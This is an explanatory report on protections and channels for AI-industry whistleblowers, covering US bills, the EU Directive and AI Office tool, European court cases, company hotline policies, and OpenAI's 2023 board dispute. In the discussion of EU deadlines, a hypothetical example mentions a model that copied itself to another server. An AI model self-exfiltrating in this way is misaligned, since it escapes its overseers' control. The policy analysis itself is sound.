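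Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with her former seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Her employer couldn't use a contract to make her give up these rights or go to private arbitration first. These remedies are stronger than those SB 53 specifies. But the bill creates no office to receive warnings and gives existing offices no money to evaluate them, so the people who receive warnings would judge AI dangers no better than they do today.

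### Three chances in Congress

Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in favour of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Cassidy, not Grassley, chairs the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which handles the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure for bills that nobody opposes. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

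Unanimous consent gives every senator a veto. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties using this veto to block one another's bills in the last week before the election campaign. With a hundred senators able to object, even a popular bill can fail, which is the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse.

In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had already proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending the protections to contractors, though Grassley's original text already covered them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), party leaders were still discussing at the start of December what to add to the final defence bill, mainly new limits on chip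 exports. It was unclear whether the final bill would include the whistleblower amendment.

The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. It included whistleblower protections, along with safety plans, twice-yearly outside audits and incident reports for the largest developers. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Depending on how courts read that clause, it might have displaced parts of SB 53, so federal protections could have replaced a California employee's state protections.

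The draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. They put the rules for the most powerful systems in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. None of the resulting bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte.

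Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses when the new Congress meets. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Grassley will lose the chairmanship he has used to pursue Meta. The new majority has promised many investigations of technology companies, so an AI insider may find more members willing to listen. A bipartisan group of House members has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to consult experts in industry and government when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus might become a useful place to send technical evidence, but it is informal and has no subpoena power of its own.

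### When nobody answers

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill requires an official to reply to a warning, and accounts of James's alert mention no deadline for a reply. Officials can have good reasons to stay silent. If Bonta had told a source that a subpoena was coming, the news might have reached OpenAI before the subpoena did. But an insider who hears nothing for two months can't tell whether investigators are preparing a case, have found a mistake in her evidence, or haven't opened her message.

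The example of ten insiders gives a rough idea of how much neglect matters. One reviewer who read every report let through 78% of sound warnings and 8% of unsound ones. If the reviewer doesn't read half of the reports, the figures fall to 39% and 4%. At even odds, this reviewer is better than open publication only if a missed warning does less than about 0.6 times the harm of a false alarm. A neglectful official can therefore damage a reporting system nearly as much as a captured one who wants to protect the company.

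An insider can guard against neglect by writing to two offices. If each office neglects half of the reports it receives, judges the rest independently, and can act alone, 62% of sound warnings get through, along with about 8% of unsound ones. The second office recovers more than half of the sound warnings that a single office would lose to neglect, and the rate of false alarms is about the same as with one diligent reviewer.

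The two offices could do even better by comparing what they have received. State attorneys general already work together on AI. A group including New York and Colorado subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about its handling of user data, children's safety and advertising, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. Employees' warnings may be harder to share, because SB 53 doesn't list other states among the bodies with which California's attorney general may share them.

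The insider also takes a legal risk by writing to both. SB 53 wouldn't protect a covered employee in California for telling James about a danger that involves no violation of the law. Grassley's bill would probably protect her for both letters, because it covers reports to any regulatory or law enforcement agency. Until Congress passes a similar bill, she would be wise to ask a lawyer before writing to James.

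## The European Union's channel and its deadlines

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires an authority that receives a whistleblower's report to answer it, usually within three months. If no appropriate action follows in that time, the whistleblower can go to the press and keep her legal protection. SB 53 contains neither rule. The directive's current text is in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). A directive tells the 27 member states what their own laws must achieve, so an insider in Dublin or Paris relies in practice on the Irish or French law.

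The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants qualify if they learned the information through work. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that it is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a field the Directive covers, such as product safety, public health or network security. They keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, but member states must penalise anyone who knowingly reports something false.

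### Channels and deadlines

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and every member state must name authorities to receive external reports. Governments must encourage people to report to the company first if it can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. The Council of the EU explained in a 2019 negotiating paper that internal reporting helps to resolve risks early. But insiders can still go straight to an authority. They can also report to the company and an authority at once, according to a guide for whistleblowers by Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

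| | Company | Public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that it has the report | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, unless this could expose the whistleblower or she asks it not to |
| Gives feedback | Within 3 months of confirming | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
| Reports the final outcome | No express duty | Yes, under national procedures |

Feedback has to cover what the recipient has done or plans to do and the grounds for it. In the example of ten insiders, explaining refusals more than halved the false alarms, so the duty to give grounds may be as valuable as the deadline. The duty to give feedback is still weaker than a duty to decide, because an authority can meet its deadline by telling the insider that it plans to investigate, and why.

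Only authorised staff may learn a whistleblower's name, or any information that could identify her, unless she expressly agrees. National law can override this for an investigation or trial, but officials must normally warn her first and give written reasons. If only three people saw a certain test, an authority that asks the company for the records of that test alone might break the confidentiality rule.

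Authorities must also protect the identity of the accused person or company during the investigation. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, because authorities can check the accusation before the public hears of it.

If the company punishes her anyway, a court must presume that her report was the reason, and the company has to prove that it had good grounds. Under SB 53 she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. She also can't sign these rights away, even in a contract like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo.

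### When an insider may go public

The Right to Warn signatories didn't define when a reporting process has failed or how long an insider must wait. Article 15 of the Directive fixes the wait and goes some way towards defining failure. According to EUR-Lex, an insider who makes a public disclosure has protection in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline.
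- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, as in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible.
- She reasonably believes that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because it is colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence, or that reporting to it would bring retaliation.

Saunders's imaginary employee Eve, who hears nothing and calls a reporter, would be protected under the first of these if she had written to an authority and waited three months (six in a justified case). Writing only to her company wouldn't be enough, because the Directive's wording requires an external report, although Koivula and Koch describe this route as open after either an internal or an external one. An insider who tries the company first and waits out its deadline could spend more than nine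 months on the two channels before she can use this route. She could avoid much of that wait by writing to both on the same day.

The case is harder if the recipients reply that they have repeated Eve's test and found nothing. The first route allows her to go public only if their action was not "appropriate", a word that the Directive's articles don't define. Koivula and Koch take it to exclude an inadequate investigation as well as silence. A court can later decide the question, whatever Eve or the company believes. The other two routes protect an insider who reasonably believes that their conditions hold, but the first has no such wording, so Eve might lose her protection if she reasonably but wrongly thought the investigation inadequate. This risk gives her a good reason to accept a refusal that follows a careful investigation, though it may also frighten an insider whose report was carelessly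 dismissed.

Three months can be longer than the time left before a model's release. The researcher in the earlier example, whose model copied itself to another server, had six weeks. The emergency route would let her go to the press immediately if she reasonably feared irreversible damage from a breach. Any colleague with the same fear but weaker evidence could also use it, which partly restores the unilateralist's curse.

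In the example of ten insiders, suppose that a fifth of those willing to report consider the danger an emergency and go straight to the press, while the others go to a single reviewer. Then 87% of sound warnings and 16% of unsound ones get through. A fallback that opened only after a refusal let through the same share of sound warnings but only 11% of unsound ones. The emergency route is therefore worth having only if waiting would do serious damage.

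The Directive also limits what an insider can safely publish. It protects her from secrecy claims only for information she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. She could probably tell a reporter that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but would struggle to justify publishing the prompts that produce it.

### Twenty-seven national laws

Member states had until December 2021 to pass laws implementing the Directive. According to Koivula and Koch, all of them had formally done so by July 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet confirmed that all the laws met its standards. Koivula and Koch also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to improve their laws, including on which breaches were covered and on protection against retaliation.

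The rules on public disclosure vary between countries too. Koivula and Koch write that many countries have added restrictions that make public disclosure a last resort. Countries may also decide whether their authorities must accept anonymous reports. An insider who knows only the Directive may therefore overestimate her protection, and should find out what her own country's law allows before she calls a reporter.

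It is harder to establish whether authorities meet their deadlines. Each year member states must tell the Commission how many external reports their authorities received, how many investigations followed and how those ended, but only if the figures are available centrally. These figures could show that an authority investigates few of its reports, but not how many of the others it was wrong to dismiss.

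### The AI Office's tool

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots, opened a reporting channel specifically for AI. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model, or another AI system that the office supervises, can send a report and supporting documents in any EU language. Eligible people include current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members, according to a passage from the Commission's FAQ in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

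A whistleblower can use a secure inbox to follow her report's progress and answer the office's questions while staying anonymous. This should help the office tell whether two anonymous reports come from two people, because it can ask each sender which test she ran and whom she discussed it with. Someone posing as two people could still lie, but would have to invent two consistent accounts.

The office promises to confirm a report within seven working days, say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists these limits, which closely follow the Directive's. The fourteen-day answer is a useful addition because an insider who has written to the wrong office finds out in about three weeks instead of three months.

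Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, reports about the same model are likely to reach the same three people, whichever country they come from, which should make the reports easier to pool. In the United States, the same reports might go to California's attorney general, New York's attorney general and a Senate committee.

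AIWI praises the channel but acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice and that the office has not yet shown it can enforce the law. AIWI also helped draft the channel's policies, so its praise isn't entirely independent.

Most staff at the leading AI companies work in the United States, where the channel offers less protection. They may use it, but AIWI warns that someone in California would have no EU protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch make an exception for people outside the EU whose employment contracts fall under EU law. SB 53 wouldn't protect reports to the AI Office, which isn't among its permitted recipients. AIWI suggests that American insiders might qualify for protection through the SEC if their company has misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and probably a lawyer. For most US staff, anonymity would be the main protection.

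### When protection began

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals with whistleblowers in one sentence, Article 87, which applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026, more than eight months after the tool opened. The Commission warned in its FAQ that until then, an employee who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation. AIWI thought this too pessimistic because it considers the AI Act a product safety law, and the Directive already covered product safety. But an insider who relied on that argument before a court had accepted it would have taken a considerable risk.

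The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but changed neither Article 87 nor its starting date, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. However, the amendments postponed many of the duties an insider might report a company for breaking. The main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An employee whose company ignores one of these requirements before then has no breach of it to report, though she might have a potential breach to report.

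The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. An insider's protection may therefore depend on when the model she warns about came to market.

The Commission's powers to investigate the providers of these models, and to have a model restricted or withdrawn, also took effect only on August 2, 2026. For the channel's first eight months, the AI Office was therefore inviting reports without any power to enforce the Act in response. An insider who reported a breach on the first day of protection was due feedback by early November, or by early February 2027 in an exceptional case. Courts have had hardly any time to interpret these rules for AI companies.

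### Dangers that break no law

The Directive protects reports of "breaches", which include acts that are lawful but defeat the purpose of a rule. If a company split one dangerous model into two smaller ones to stay below a legal threshold, the Directive would probably protect an employee who reported it. A danger that no rule addresses is not a breach, but member states may protect more reports than the Directive requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, for example, also covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

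The researcher's bioweapon result doesn't in itself show a breach, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. But the Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", and the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Once her managers have decided to release the model in the EU without fixing the problem, she can probably report the coming breach. Her position is weaker if they keep the model for internal use. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use qualify.

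The AI Office could still act on some warnings that involve no breach. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then get access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk.

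The tool also invites reports about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. But Article 87 protects people who report infringements. An insider who sends the office evidence of a danger that breaks no law could therefore have no protection under the Directive if her employer finds out, even though the office asked for such reports and may be able to act on them.

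### The European Court of Human Rights

An insider whose disclosure the Directive doesn't cover may still have a claim under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, applies the Convention to 46 countries. They include the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and where the Directive doesn't apply.

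The leading case is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors in a case against police officers. The Court ruled that his dismissal violated Article 10. It considered six factors: whether he had another way to report, how much the public needed the information, whether it was authentic, what damage the disclosure did, what his motives were, and how severely his employer punished him.

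The judges held that an employee should first go to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort, when the alternatives are clearly impracticable. Guja met this condition because Moldova had no procedure for such reports and his superior had known about the letters but shown no sign of acting on them. The Right to Warn signatories similarly hold that insiders should be free to speak publicly until an adequate process exists.

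*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) went further by protecting a disclosure about lawful conduct. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist tax documents about the firm's multinational clients. The tax arrangements were legal. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, but the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber found that the conviction violated Article 10. It accepted that protection can cover disclosures about lawful but reprehensible conduct, and even information that feeds a serious public debate, though the case for disclosure is strongest when someone has broken the law.

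The Grand Chamber still regarded internal channels as the best route in principle. But it allowed insiders to disclose information externally when those channels are unreliable, when using them would invite retaliation, or when the information concerns the employer's basic activity. PwC's managers could hardly have treated ordinary tax work for clients as misconduct, so an internal report would have achieved nothing. An AI researcher who believes that training ever more powerful models is itself too dangerous might make the same argument, because that training is her company's basic activity, but a researcher who believes that a colleague ran a test badly could not.

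The Court's approach suits unfamiliar dangers better than a list of breaches does, because judges can weigh how serious the danger was, how carefully the insider checked her evidence and how much harm publication did. This weighing also makes the outcome hard to predict. An insider knows from the Directive that she must wait three months, but under *Guja* and *Halet* she has to guess how judges will balance several considerations, and she may wait years for their decision. Halet passed on his documents in 2012 and won his case more than ten years later.

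## Company hotlines, at AI developers and under test

Most insiders try their own company before they go to a regulator. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the problem internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on AI developers to publish their reporting policies. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but each company still decides who reads the reports, how to judge them and how much of the procedure to make public.

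### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI has published more than its competitors. Its current Raising Concerns Policy, adopted in January (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees, interns and contractors. They can take concerns to their manager, the legal or personnel department, the Compliance team, or an anonymous Integrity Line that Compliance runs. The policy lists former staff as covered only in the EU, where the Whistleblower Directive requires it.

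OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the report raises an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance discusses it with experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review isn't a formal investigation. The company sets no deadline for it and promises only to tell the insider when it is over.

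Suppose the researcher with the bioweapon result reports that managers saw her test and decided to release the model anyway. Compliance could find that the appropriate managers had the information they needed, and close the case without anyone asking whether their decision was wrong. This kind of review would catch the fairly common failure in which a result never reaches the decision-makers, but it wouldn't help much when they know the result and make a bad decision.

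The wording of her report may matter a lot, because OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework among the safety concerns. She has a good claim to an investigation if she writes that a manager knowingly skipped a required test, but she'll probably get the informal review if she writes that the testing was inadequate.

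The board may never see either kind of report. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and Compliance may take a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the quarterly reports to directors or the monthly updates to whistleblowers that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both in practice. An insider who disagrees with the outcome also has no appeal.

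No outside body receives reports automatically, but OpenAI says its personnel are always free to go to a public authority without telling the company. It names the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. OpenAI's promise covers all its personnel, so it is broader than SB 53, but AIWI doubts that an employee could enforce it in court where no statute supports it.

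The promise doesn't extend to nonprofit evaluators or reporters. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. An employee could therefore lose her job for sending METR a document that the company would allow her to send to the attorney general. The dispute over the three researchers whom OpenAI fired seems to be about this boundary. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI attributes the firings to breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Koch, who leads AIWI, wrote the article with two co-authors to argue against self-policing, so it isn't a neutral account.

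### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's published policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Insiders can report anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, a hotline provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic had not published its policies for other kinds of misconduct.

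The recipient understands the subject and probably has the authority to fix a problem quickly. But he is also an executive responsible for the rules the company may have broken, and the board isn't among the recipients AIWI describes. What an insider can report also depends on what the RSP contains, because employees can't report a breach of a commitment the company has already withdrawn. Anthropic revised the RSP in February 2026, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. The same problem could arise at any developer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) relays a Future of Life Institute finding that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments.

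Most of the evidence on the other companies is self-reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) prints questionnaire answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, some of which are in the table. The entry on whom xAI protects comes from the institute's earlier *Survey Responses* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
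| Covers dangers that break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whom it protects | Current employees and contractors | Also former employees, research partners and suppliers | Also former employees, research partners and suppliers | Employees |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
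| Protects reports outside the company | Fully | Fully | Fully | Only to a competent authority |

The system Google DeepMind described is the best on paper. The company said insiders can report to a board member or committee, an ethics officer or an independent third party, among others, and that AI experts work within the reporting function. It also claimed to acknowledge reports within 7 days, give updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, after which an insider may go to a regulator. Former staff and contractors have fewer channels. Google has published its code of conduct but not the internal policies that would contain these terms.

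xAI's answers describe a much weaker system. Its policy isn't public, covers only violations of law, and sets no deadlines. The legal department oversees reports, which can go to a manager, the lawyers, the personnel department or a public authority.

Meta wasn't among the companies that answered. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) lists Meta's public code of conduct and hotline website among its sources. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Meta 8 out of 10 for how easily people can find its policy but only 2 for the range of people it protects. Meta's overall score was 2.2, against 4.9 for Google, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Anthropic and 1.0 for xAI.

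These scores deserve some caution because Google's and Anthropic's increases seem to depend heavily on their questionnaire answers, which outsiders could not check. In the July edition, Google scored 1.54 and Anthropic 2.44, while ISO 37002, an international standard for reporting systems, scored 8.35. Neither company published a full policy between July and November. All four companies that answered the questionnaire, including xAI, also claimed the highest available level of investigative independence.

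In the institute's questionnaire, OpenAI claimed full protection for disclosures to external parties, a category in which the institute included accredited journalists. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and the current policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

### Can an insider check that she is anonymous?

The Right to Warn signatories asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process, so that insiders wouldn't have to take the company's word for it. None of the published descriptions offers quite that. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with them without learning their names. This assurance is useful and may well be true, but users have no way to test it.

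OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 version promises to respect requests for anonymity but no longer contains that prohibition. The prohibition would be worth restoring, because technical protection doesn't stop a manager from guessing who wrote a report.

An insider can reduce the risk by reporting from her own device on a private network. Anthropic's platform allows this because its link works without a company login. A former employee can't use a channel that requires such a login, even if the policy gives her the right to.

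### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign asks companies to publish at least their full reporting policies, and ideally figures on how well the channels work, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many whistleblowers later leave.

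OpenAI had already published a policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its policy on RSP breaches in December 2025. By late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. The Information reported that one company, which AIWI did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

The campaign may have changed OpenAI's policy more than it increased the number of companies that publish theirs. AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version and found that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the critique, so the critique may not explain every change. AIWI counts the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update among the main improvements, but OpenAI promises these only for misconduct reports. An employee who relied on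 AIWI's summary might wrongly expect the same deadlines for a safety concern.

None of the major AI companies regularly publishes figures on how its whistleblowing channel performs. Anthropic has come closest, by promising to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. Publishing such figures is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

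### Do insiders trust these channels?

Evidence on hotlines at AI developers is thin. AIWI, a whistleblower charity, interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies, and says that a large share didn't know about their employer's reporting system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report. AIWI gives no percentages, and the people who talk to it may be more suspicious than their colleagues.

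AIWI and Coventry University are running a better, anonymous survey that asks staff at six developers what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. To filter out impostors, the researchers include questions that only a real employee is likely to answer correctly. But participants still select themselves, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, so an employee probably won't learn from the results whether her own company's hotline is trustworthy.

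*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure from a survey by Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% would include someone who kept quiet because they thought a sales claim was exaggerated. Speaking up in a meeting also differs from filing an anonymous report, and some of the people who stayed silent might be the ones who would use a hotline.

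Fear of retaliation has some basis. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, and the National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels. The 95% partly reflects how common internal reporting is. If three-quarters of whistleblowers start inside the company, they would account for three-quarters of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside. The remaining 20 points may reflect a real difference in risk, but the size of that difference is hard to estimate because the two figures describe different groups of people.

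AIWI has also compared six AI whistleblowers whose names are public. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and each case led to some change there. This comparison can't show that internal channels usually fail. When a channel works, the public rarely learns the insider's name, so the successes would be missing from the sample.

### Calling the hotline

Outside AI, researchers have tested hotlines more directly. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) submitted test reports to the hotlines of nearly 250 firms and recorded what happened. About a fifth of the firms had some obstacle that would have hindered someone making a real report.

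The great strength of this method is that it doesn't depend on the company's own description. A firm can publish an excellent policy and never notice that its web form is broken, especially if it takes a lack of reports as a sign that all is well.

In the example of ten insiders, a single reviewer let through 78% of sound warnings. Suppose one company in five has a hotline that doesn't work at all. The fault blocks all ten insiders at once, so across many companies only 62% of sound warnings would get through. That is probably too pessimistic, since a broken hotline may only delay a determined reporter. The loss is still large, and a company could find the fault by calling its own number.

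Test reports can't show much about what happens after a company accepts one. A hotline could do well on the test and still send every serious complaint to the person it accuses. The allegations are invented, so an investigator has no real misconduct to find or miss. The tester also has no job to lose, so the method can't measure retaliation.

### Counting the reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied reports by real employees, using records from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic uses. The records covered nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, according to AIWI, which cites the study. Stubben and Welch compared the number of reports at each company with the government fines and lawsuits it later faced.

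Companies with more internal reports had fewer fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years. A large number of internal reports may therefore mean that employees speak up while managers can still fix the problem, rather than that the company is in trouble.

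But nobody assigned the number of reports at random. Suppose a well-run company has 80 problems, and its employees trust their managers enough to report three-quarters of the problems, or 60. A badly run company has 200 problems, but its frightened employees report only a tenth, or 20. The first company will have more reports and probably fewer lawsuits, even if neither hotline led to any corrections. Adjusting for size and industry wouldn't remove this difference, because company accounts don't record how much employees trust their managers.

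The bias can also run the other way, because if two workforces are equally willing to speak, the company with more misconduct will receive more reports and more lawsuits. That would hide some of the benefit of a good hotline. A convincing test would have to change only the willingness to report, for instance by advertising the hotline at randomly chosen offices and comparing outcomes there with those at the other offices.

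A drop in fines also can't show whether confidential review buries warnings. It might mean that the company repaired the damage, or that employees who would have gone to a regulator went to the hotline instead and the regulator never heard about the problem.

EQS, a firm that sells reporting systems, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. AIWI cites the survey as showing that a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct uncovered over 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. That percentage is similarly limited because it can't include losses the companies never discovered.

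### From stolen money to disputed dangers

Most misconduct that a hotline handles leaves evidence that an ordinary investigator can interpret. If an employee charges a family holiday to the company, for example, the investigator can check the invoice against the expense rules. In the bioweapon case, everyone may agree on what the model wrote but disagree about whether it would help a novice, whether the same advice is in a textbook, and how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI gives roughly this reason for handling safety concerns separately, saying that people can disagree about them in good faith.

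Soltes's result carries over to AI companies fairly well, because a broken form will stop a technical warning just as it stops a complaint about expenses. Repeating his test on the handful of companies that matter most would also be inexpensive. But a working form is only the minimum, because whoever reads the report also has to recognise that a few lines of test output are urgent and find someone able to judge them who didn't approve the release.

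The Stubben and Welch result is much less useful for warnings about dangerous AI models. One such warning would barely change the total among hundreds of complaints about pay and harassment, so the volume of reports is almost no help in predicting how a company would treat it. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of success when the danger breaks no law, because a company could ignore every such warning for years without being fined, until the harm occurred.

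Neither study measures how often a reviewer accepts sound warnings and rejects unsound ones, the two rates behind the example of ten insiders. A company could estimate them by extending Soltes's method. With the board's approval, testers could submit technical reports with known answers, some based on real faults that engineers had since fixed and others on tests with a hidden mistake. They would record how many reports the reviewers judged correctly and how long the reviews took. The testers would have to make sure the reviewers didn't already know about the fixed faults, and withdraw each report before it delayed a release. The board would learn more about its hotline from even twenty such reports than from the number of calls.

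## OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, after two of his senior colleagues had brought the directors concerns about his honesty and management. He returned to the job within five days. This is the best-documented case of AI insiders taking a warning to a board, because most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers took depositions in 2025, and a jury in Oakland heard the evidence in April and May 2026 and found against Musk, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

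The six-member board governed the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the seats. The other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors who didn't work for the company. McCauley testified that she had understood the structure as a way to resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra.

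### The memo

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had waited until several directors left, because most of the board had seemed friendly to Altman. In 2023 he described his concerns to the independent directors, and one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. At the directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. His account differs from Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which describes a year of collecting evidence.

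Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already written a list of complaints about Altman's management in September 2022 and apparently given it to him directly, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She also spoke to the directors herself, and Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in their decision.

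Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He was afraid that it would leak, and he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The full board included both of the men he was accusing. In 2023 Sutskever had to keep the memo from them himself, but SB 53 now requires large developers to keep reports made through their internal channels from any director the employee has accused.

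### How many sources were there?

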